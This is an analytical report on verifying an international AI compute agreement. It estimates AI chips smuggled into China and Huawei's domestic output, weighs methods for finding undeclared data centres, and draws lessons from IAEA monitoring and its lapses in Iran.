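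75 dealers × 1,560 chips = 117,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, which raises the figure for 2024 to 143,000 chips. The range per dealer is very wide because a shop with a few dozen chips a month and a broker with a $120 million order each count as one dealer. For 2024 and 2025 together, the full resale model has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

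Epoch AI then ran both models many times and averaged the results, giving the diversion model more weight. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is narrower than either model's partly because high and low results cancel in the average. Both models rely on what reporters managed to find, and they share some cases, so their errors are related and the narrower interval may overstate how much is known.

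Two earlier estimates are available for comparison. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their work to make a projection for 2025. Brackets show 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
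|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

For the two years combined, Epoch AI estimates 23 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 per cent more capacity, because it assumes that smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newer models.

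Agreement among the three estimates is limited evidence of their accuracy, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS ranges for dealers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical dealer, all three would be wrong in the same direction. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records instead. It counted only chips named in documents from a six-month period and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

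### Comparing two countries' customs records

Customs records can provide a partly independent check, because two governments record each legal shipment. Analysts can compare the exporter's figures with the importer's, using what they call *mirror* trade data.

According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If every server in the $3.2 billion gap were an AI server, the gap would represent about 94,000 AI chips at $34,000 per chip, the average in Megaspeed's import figures.

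Mirror figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by the destination known when the goods leave. If a server is assembled in Malaysia, sold to a distributor in Singapore and resold to a Chinese company, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not enter the export statistics at all. Import values generally include freight and insurance, while export values generally do not. The two countries may also count a shipment in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January.

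Freight adds a few per cent to the value, and a delay over the New Year affects only the last weeks' trade, so neither could turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion, but trade through a third country could. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Analysts could test the third-country explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong exceed what those places recorded as Malaysian goods for their own use.

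The main customs heading for computers, 8471, covers both laptops and AI servers, so a rise in one can look like a rise in the other. Even figures for a single country depend on how each source groups the codes. For March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia as $1.87 billion, while TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion, though both cite Taiwan's trade administration.

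The direction of the Malaysian gap fits the incentives. An exporter breaking American rules has good reason to mislead Malaysian officials, but the Chinese importer may have little reason to mislead Chinese ones. Once a chip agreement required China to account for its chips, an importer working with the government could leave a shipment out of the Chinese records too, and comparing the two countries' records would show no gap. Old customs data, recorded before anyone expected to use them for verification, are therefore more useful than new data, and the parties should copy them before the starting date.

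### When the declaring state makes its own chips

Imported chips leave a record in another country, but chips that a state makes and keeps may not. China is the main case. Its leading AI chip designer, Huawei, sells the Ascend line and increasingly relies on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. It reached the 2026 figure by asking how much memory Huawei could obtain:

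| Source of memory | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese-made HBM would support only 16 per cent of the total, so an investigator who looked only at Chinese memory plants would miss most of the chips. Counting chips by their memory works well only until a designer finds a substitute, and Huawei redesigned one model to work without HBM. Even a complete record of the world's HBM would therefore miss half of the output.

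The stockpiles are no easier to measure. SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim both estimate that Huawei illicitly obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would make 1.4 to 1.5 million chips after some losses. Counting dies as chips would roughly double the estimate. TSMC presumably recorded the wafers under another customer's name.

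*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, identified HBM as the bottleneck. The firm counted 13 million stockpiled stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected Huawei to use them up by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI assumes that some lasted into 2026. The disagreement matters because used stacks are in chips that the state should declare, while stacks still in a warehouse could later go into hidden chips.

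Estimates of how many chips Huawei could make depend on which shortage the analyst considers. Wccftech reports that the capacity available at TSMC and SMIC would allow 805,000 910Cs, but that there is not enough HBM for them. For the following year, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese-made HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. Substitutes, stockpiles and smuggling account for most of the difference between 240,000 and Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million, and outsiders have the least information about these sources.

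Revenue does not settle whether Epoch AI's unit counts for Huawei are right. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects $12 billion in 2026. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's unit counts gives about $9,400 a chip for 2025 and $8,000 for 2026. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the best 2026 model, and if every chip sold at that price, $12 billion would buy only 600,000. The other models are probably cheaper, and Huawei may keep many chips for its own data centres without recording a sale, but the unit counts could also be too high.

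Public evidence on yields is thinner still. SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does on similar processes, but published estimates rarely agree on a percentage. An Ascend takes about eight months to make from the start of the wafer, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At a steady 1.5 million chips a year, eight months of production is a million chips, so on the starting date China's factories could hold material for a million Ascends that did not yet count as chips. A declaration should cover unfinished wafers and stored HBM as well as finished chips, and inspectors should be able to follow them through the plant.

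China would have the opposite problem with the American stock. American companies and their suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea hold most of the sales records, and Beijing would have little reason to trust Washington's summary of them. Each side would need to see the original records or agree on auditors who could.

### A worked interval for China

The example below combines these pieces to estimate China's stock, in H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. It uses that date because the smuggling estimate stops there.

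Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia chips bought through official channels since 2022 is 400,000. Its figures for all legal and domestic chips imply a total of 1 million to 1.2 million. The lower figure is 5 per cent of the world stock, and the 300,000 chips in alleged smuggling cases would equal a quarter of the higher one. Subtracting the Nvidia chips leaves 600,000 to 800,000, mostly Huawei's. The table uses 700,000 and sets exports at zero, since Huawei seems to have sold few chips abroad. The ranges in the table's first two rows are illustrative, and the domestic one is wide because of the disagreements over Huawei.

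| Part of the stock | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia sales | 350,000 | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| Domestic production | 500,000 | 700,000 | 900,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |

The middle figures add up to 1.76 million. Adding the three low figures would exaggerate the uncertainty, since all three are unlikely to be low at once. If the errors are independent, a common approximation is to square each distance from the middle, add the squares and take the square root. In thousands:

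downwards: √(50² + 200² + 370²) = 424
upwards: √(50² + 200² + 940²) = 962

That gives a range of about 1.34 to 2.72 million before retirements.

Retirements are hard to estimate. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years, but this includes chips that owners replace while they still work, so it does not measure how quickly chips fail. If every chip lasted at least three years, only those bought in 2022 could have been retired by the end of 2025, and they were few and slow by later standards. If chips were instead retired at a constant rate, with an average life of three years, 28 per cent of a batch would be gone after one year (1 − e^(−1/3)). Much of China's capacity was about a year old, so the table's upper limit for retirements is a quarter.

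| Retired by the end of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 million | 1.76 million | 2.72 million |
| A quarter | 1.00 million | 1.32 million | 2.04 million |

The stock was therefore probably between 1.0 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The estimate excludes chips from smaller Chinese designers, chips from before 2022, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Inspectors might prefer the upper row, because a retired chip that nobody saw destroyed may still work.

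This estimate would give inspectors strong grounds to challenge a Chinese declaration of 600,000 but no grounds to challenge one of 1.5 million, even though as many as 1.2 million could still be missing from the declaration. The estimate's range is 1.7 million wide, about 21 times the 80,000 hidden H100s that could be used to break a 10^27 limit within a year.

Opening Huawei's production records would barely improve the estimate of the 2025 stock. Even if they removed all doubt about domestic output, the upper end would fall only from 2.72 to 2.70 million, because nearly all of the upward uncertainty comes from smuggling. The records would matter more for a later starting date. If Epoch AI is right about 2026, Huawei added more capacity in that year alone than the 700,000 in the table for all earlier years.

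To reduce the uncertainty about smuggling, inspectors would need Nvidia and the server assemblers to provide the serial numbers of the chips they sold. Inspectors could then compare these numbers with the parties' declarations and ask the last recorded buyer about each undeclared chip. Some of those chips would have been scrapped or would be in countries outside the agreement. The rest would be missing, and inspectors could start searching for each one using its last recorded buyer and date of sale.

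## Searching for chips and data centres that were not declared

If a chip with a recorded serial number goes missing, inspectors can question its buyer. They have no such lead for chips that a state made itself and kept out of its production records, so they need to find the building that houses the chips or a person who knows where it is.

### Searching once, at the start

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three problems: stopping chips in monitored buildings from doing forbidden work, making sure that every new chip goes into a monitored building, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They argue that if an agreement solves the problem of new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when a party joins, because hidden sites can't receive new hardware after that.

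Arms inspectors have controlled new supply before. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Chips are smaller and far more numerous than missiles, but only a few plants make them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the parties could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

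The search at entry can continue for years, because a site that inspectors miss in the first month will still be there in the third year. The argument for searching only at entry depends on near-perfect control of new chips. If 2,500 chips a year escape the records, as in the earlier example, inspectors will always have something new to search for.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the detail concerns chips already under control. Two of the proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no method for finding hidden sites. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first as training limits fall. A lower limit means searching for smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings, while a camera pointed at a declared chip works equally well under any limit.

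### Cooling plant seen from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what that equipment would look like at sites of three different sizes.

| Site size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other buildings that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
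| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites would fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out. The smallest would fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

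The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 MW comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in his sample above that size and missed the only four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence for a sharp limit. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4). The sample also included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than any published by researchers.

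Clymer's test was also easier than a real search, because he could score the classifier only on sites he already knew were data centres. Inspectors would have to pick data centres out from all the other buildings in a country. If they searched a million buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have to rule out 1,000 ordinary buildings, perhaps to find one hidden site.

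Infrared images might help, since they record heat directly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think the heat from a large group of chips would be hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could fairly easily hide the difference between cooling for AI chips and cooling for other computers. The two groups are partly answering different questions, because an image may show that a building gives off a lot of heat but not what kind of machine produces it.

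A fixed limit in megawatts will also allow more computing capacity to go undetected as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings that a known data centre in Nebraska has 237 MW of power for computing and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site with the same mix of chips would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 then. For the starting stock, inspectors should therefore ask which chips a state could have bought before the starting date, rather than assume that 10 MW always means 10,000 H100-equivalents.

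### Electricity, permits and payments

Data centres tend to draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records can therefore point to a site that looks ordinary from above. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. A steady load of 10 MW therefore justifies a closer look, but it doesn't show that a site is an AI data centre.

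At 1 MW, similar customers also include large hospitals and cold stores. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with satellite images, because the two depend on different features of a site. A plain warehouse with a load of 10 MW would deserve a visit, even though neither the image nor the electricity bill would justify one alone. But the utility is usually in the country under suspicion, so inspectors need its cooperation or have to rely on spies.

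Epoch AI, which has no power to demand records, looked for large AI data centres in news reports and existing databases, then confirmed the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located sites housing about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or some 3 million chips. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, so the other 85 per cent are not all hard to find. Still, it told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in any report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. Clymer's classifier began to succeed at a tenth of that size, but it can recognise a site only after someone has thought to examine an image of it.

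Baker and colleagues point out that companies selling transformers, backup generators and specialised cooling equipment for data centres could disclose their customers to inspectors. Wasil and colleagues also propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Inspectors could compare the payments with customs records and the declaration. If a small property company had bought 30 MW of cooling equipment for an undeclared address, for example, they could investigate that address first.

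Other kinds of sensing have narrower uses. Most of the distinctive network traffic from a training run stays inside the building, so intercepting outside communications may reveal little. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling machinery can help with underground sites, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

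### How large a hidden site could be

All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. For owners who are, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal, and describe the range as highly uncertain because few people have studied it. The number of chips without a known owner roughly limits the size of any single hidden site, but that number is around a million, which is too high to help much.

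The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide in total. According to the result quoted by a commenter on its post *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is the group's 80 per cent interval, and it assumes that China began diverting chips a year before an agreement and that the United States carried out the group's plan competently. The range would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, out of the roughly 20 million that existed at the end of 2025. The estimate comes from a model, not a trial, and the post says that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

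How useful these searches are to an agreement depends on its training limit. The 80,000 hidden H100s that could break a 10^27 limit within a year would draw about 80 MW in a single building, which a satellite search would have a good chance of finding. The 800 that could break a 10^25 limit would draw less than 1 MW, and no published method of searching for buildings comes close to reliably finding a site that small.

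### Following the chips or finding the buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips, partly because a cheat could spread a training run across small sites. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think this is too little power to reveal the site. Clymer's results neither support nor contradict that claim, because 6 MW falls in the gap in his sample.

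They also argue that a search for data centres would cover too many irrelevant buildings. In 2024, more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. A rule that made states reveal every data centre above, say, 5 MW would cover many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. States would resist inspections there, and inspectors who got in would end up looking for AI chips anyway. Following the chips from the few factories that make them avoids much of this trouble.

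The evidence for Scher and Thiergart's view is mixed. Google has trained models across several of its data centres, so spreading a run over distant sites is feasible for a company with very fast private links. It is less certain that this would work as well among small hidden sites, and Scher and Thiergart say they have only a cursory understanding of the research. No one has tracked chips from the factory on the scale they propose. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China despite American export controls, which lack a chip registry.

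Their argument is weaker for chips already in use, because searching for buildings may be the only way to find a chip that has changed hands several times. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centres. They would rely more on monitoring chips when the opponent is a hostile state, and think that monitoring data centres may be enough for a government regulating its own companies.

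Baker and colleagues at RAND also doubt that searches from outside are enough. They class satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a capable state could defeat each of them. Like Scher and Thiergart, they would track new chips from manufacture to destruction. For old chips, they rely more on people disclosing what they know. Spreading training over small sites makes each site harder to see from above, but tends to involve more staff, any of whom might reveal the work.

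### People who know

Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out most of the electricians, guards and suppliers who would know that a data centre existed.

A simple model shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

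1 − 0.995^300 = 78 per cent

With 30 people, the chance that at least one talks is 14 per cent. Nobody has measured the 0.5 per cent, and a state would choose people who were much less likely to talk than average. The contributor counts may also mislead, because they come from companies building leading models in the open, whereas a small group could look after a building full of idle chips. Baker and colleagues expect that fewer people may be involved in AI development as AI systems take over more of the work, although some people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

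A whistleblower can help only if she knows what her government declared. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees see some of the declared information in confidence. They would also have inspectors meet staff regularly in person, since a state could otherwise stop a whistleblower from contacting them. An agreement could also offer rewards. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. The case shows that insiders will report a company when the law protects them. But money is less likely to persuade an engineer who may be risking prison by reporting her own government to foreigners.

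Inspectors interview people in the hope that someone will reveal something by accident. They might ask twenty technicians separately where they worked last spring and compare the answers. A group can agree on a false story, but each member has to remember it and tell it convincingly. The state will want to limit the questions to protect its secrets, and Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a narrow list in advance. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the RAND team does not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

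National intelligence agencies can search without the other state's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them, and they helped it in North Korea. Smaller countries could benefit from the rivalry between larger ones, because the United States and China each have their own reasons to look for the other's hidden chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood electronic channels with disinformation. The article also acknowledges that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate.

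Treaties can make such searches easier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They found ten clauses that forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen were in bilateral treaties. Under a ban on concealment, inspectors who caught a state deliberately hiding a site could treat the hiding itself as a violation, even before they knew how many chips were inside.

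Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, which seems fair for technical layers such as chip security and power sensors. It is less convincing for whistleblowing, interviews and human spies, because all three depend on the same people. Three independent methods that each had a 40 per cent chance of finding a site would together have a 78 per cent chance. But if a state had kept the secret within a small, loyal group, all three would probably fail together.

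None of this evidence comes from testing the methods on hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues based their working paper on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and they say that many of the technical layers have yet to be built or stress-tested. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying have long records, but in other fields. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reaches the more confident conclusion that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret". No agreement is in force, so this remains a prediction. A government could test it cheaply by setting up a small undeclared site in its own country and asking a team that does not know the location to find it.

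### Demanding to see inside

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site that one party suspects, whether or not the other party declared it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections.

Treaties differ over who may demand such a visit and how easily others can stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member may request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has never taken effect, the accuser would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 council members. In the nuclear safeguards system, the IAEA itself asks for a special inspection, as it did in North Korea. The chemical rule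 looks better for chips, because a state with many allies would find it much easier to prevent 30 votes in favour of an inspection than to gather three-quarters of the council against one.

The chemical treaty also lets the inspected state cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, as long as it satisfies the inspectors by other means. A chip agreement would need a similar rule for classified computer halls, so that inspectors could check that the racks held no AI chips without learning what the other machines were doing.

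In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that states tend not to demand such inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Accusers may also hesitate because they might have to reveal how they learned about the site, and because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass them and perhaps prompt a demand in return. The patron explanation applies less well to the United States and China, which need no protector. Each would readily suspect the other, but an accusation could end an agreement they had spent years negotiating.

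To get around this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in data from a monitoring network should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that owners chose to send. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and does not settle how sensitive the triggers should be.

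Whether the system worked would depend on what triggered an inspection. A published estimate is that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. If there are about 20,000, a trigger that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them in a year would send inspectors on about 200 needless visits, many to buildings whose owners objected. A less sensitive trigger would miss more undeclared sites. Much of the data would also come from the inspected state or from sites it had already declared, so it would be least useful for finding undeclared ones.

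An automatic system would also need someone neutral to run it. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, 95 per cent of bilateral inspection arrangements used the parties' own inspectors. If the United States and China followed that pattern, American officials would have to decide whether to act on an alarm about a Chinese site, so any accusation would still come from the United States. Even if a neutral body ran the system, the state could refuse to let the inspectors in. Other governments would then have to decide how to respond, and a powerful patron could protect the state at that stage instead.

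## Keeping the record unbroken, and repairing it after a gap

Nuclear inspectors use containment and surveillance to preserve continuity of knowledge. Containment means the walls, containers and seals that keep an item in place or reveal that someone has moved it. Surveillance means the cameras and other instruments that record movements. When these fail, inspectors must work out how much of the original count they can still rely on.

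### Seals, cameras and tags

A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. Inspectors have to be sure that the seal they find is the one they left. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has random marks inside its cap. Staff photograph the marks before inspectors fit the seal and check them again after its removal, so anyone who replaced the seal would have to copy them. Inspectors also need to examine the container itself, since someone could leave the seal on the door intact and get in by unscrewing the back panel.

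Cameras suit places where a seal would get in the way of ongoing work. Inspectors later check the images for movements that the operator did not report. Tags identify each item, so inspectors can tell apart uranium cylinders that look the same.

These devices preserve earlier measurements but don't make new ones. If inspectors weighed a cylinder in March and find its seal intact in September, they can still use the March weight, though any error in it remains. If the seal is broken, the weight is in doubt only from the date someone last saw the seal intact. Frequent visits therefore keep gaps in the record short.

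### Two devices that fail in different ways

For most items, a broken seal is a minor problem because inspectors can measure again. Spent reactor fuel in dry storage is much harder to remeasure because it sits in heavy closed casks, so inspectors verify it before it goes in. They made preparations to do this in October 2026 at Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power plant, which expects to move spent fuel into a new dry store in 2027, according to a Persian text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

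For material like this, the IAEA's glossary describes a dual system, in which two devices work independently and no single fault or act of tampering can defeat both. A seal and a camera would qualify, but two cameras on the same power supply would not. If each device has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.04 per cent of years. If both depend on a power supply that fails in 1 per cent of years, the chance of losing both is at least 25 times as high.

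Chips are easy to recount, so one device may be enough to protect a count. If an agreement also limits what chips may do, the instruments worth duplicating are those that record chip use, because use cannot be measured afterward.

### The same tools in a data centre

No international agreement has yet put a data centre under seal, so the arrangement below is a sketch that draws on nuclear practice. The example site has 10,000 chips, with eight in each of its 1,250 servers.

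Each server would carry a tag across the joint between its lid and its case, so opening the server would tear the tag. The register would link the tag to the identities of the eight chips inside. On a routine visit, inspectors could check the tags on a random sample of servers and open only a few of them. Remote location checks might cover some of the chips between visits.

Inspectors would watch the exits rather than seal the whole hall, because technicians need to get in to replace failed chips. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, 500 of the site's chips would fail annually, or about ten a week. Inspectors would put cameras at the doors and the loading bay, and seals on the emergency exits. A camera would record a server on a trolley, but a single H100 module fits in a rucksack, so guards would also have to search or scan bags. Cameras that face the doors reveal nothing about the work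 on the machines, so owners should find them easier to accept.

Technicians could do repairs twice a week at a fixed bench under a camera, with an inspector present when possible. They would record the identities of the removed chip and its replacement, then fit a new tag. Failed chips would go into a locked cage with the spares, under seal and on camera, until an inspector could watch their destruction. If a chip went back to the manufacturer, the manufacturer would check its identity and confirm that it had arrived. The manufacturer might send back a different chip, so the register should close the old entry and open a new one.

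### Iran's centrifuges: production that nobody watched

Inspectors in Iran have lost track of both the production of centrifuges and the uranium that centrifuges enrich. The two losses have different causes, and only the uranium record may be repairable.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed in a tube called a rotor. Some models join several lengths of tube with flexible sections called bellows. Under a 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, the IAEA continuously monitored the equipment that made rotors and bellows. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so inspectors with a complete record of rotor production would have known the maximum number of centrifuges Iran could own.

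The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran abandoned its commitments in stages until it stopped implementing them altogether in February 2021. From that month, it denied the IAEA the recordings from its centrifuge workshops, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. In June 2022, it made the agency remove its monitoring equipment. The agency reinstalled a few cameras in the workshops in May 2023, but Iran still withheld the recordings.

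While the original cameras were running, Iran could have repaired much of the damage by handing over the recordings. During this dispute, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned his board that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge was declining, according to the conflict research organization Crisis Group. After the cameras came down, there were no new recordings to hand over. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency cannot restore its knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

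Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and count the machines there. Before June 2025, they knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 linked groups, or cascades, but did not know how many more Iran had in storage or at other sites. In 2024 they watched lorries bring advanced IR-6 centrifuges into Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran had told them to expect hundreds of extra machines, but they did not know where the machines had come from, according to Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025).

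Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, calculates that Iran would have over 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges if it had made 10 per cent more than it installed at its declared sites from February 2021 to May 2025. That implies it installed about 13,000 in that period. The IAEA mentions five cascades with up to 870 IR-6 centrifuges in total, or about 174 each, so 1,300 machines would fill seven cascades of that size.

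The 10 per cent figure is an illustrative assumption. Iran may have made no spares, or 20 per cent more machines than it installed, and inspectors have no production figure that would rule out either.

### Iran's uranium: a stock that inspectors had measured

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

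The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. For the other 8 kilograms, the agency relied on Iran's information and on estimates of what the plants had produced.

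Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where this uranium is now. It would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across, according to Rauf, so moving it would not take a large convoy. On the first day of the attacks, Iran told the IAEA that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear materials. In early 2026 the agency saw vehicles on satellite images regularly using the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to check the stock, but Iran did not let it in, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recounts.

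### Why one gap is easier to close

If Iran readmitted the inspectors, they could look for the cylinders, read the tags, weigh and sample the uranium, and compare the results with their records from before the attacks. If they found 400 kilograms, all still at 60 per cent, Iran would have to explain the other 40.9 kilograms, which would contain 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Even if Iran had since enriched or diluted some of the uranium, inspectors could draw up the balance in uranium-235, as they did in South Africa.

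The work would still be slow and perhaps inconclusive. Bombs may have burst some cylinders and scattered their contents. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, expects inspectors to face unexploded weapons and toxic uranium compounds in the rubble. If Iran said that the missing uranium lay under a collapsed tunnel, inspectors might be unable to check, but they would at least know how much was missing.

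Inspectors would learn much less from counting the centrifuges. If they found 1,000 spare machines in a warehouse, they could not say whether Iran had made 1,000 or 2,300, because they have no earlier total to compare with the count, and any machines still hidden would never have been recorded. In effect, four years without monitoring turned a stock that the IAEA had been tracking into one with an unaudited start.

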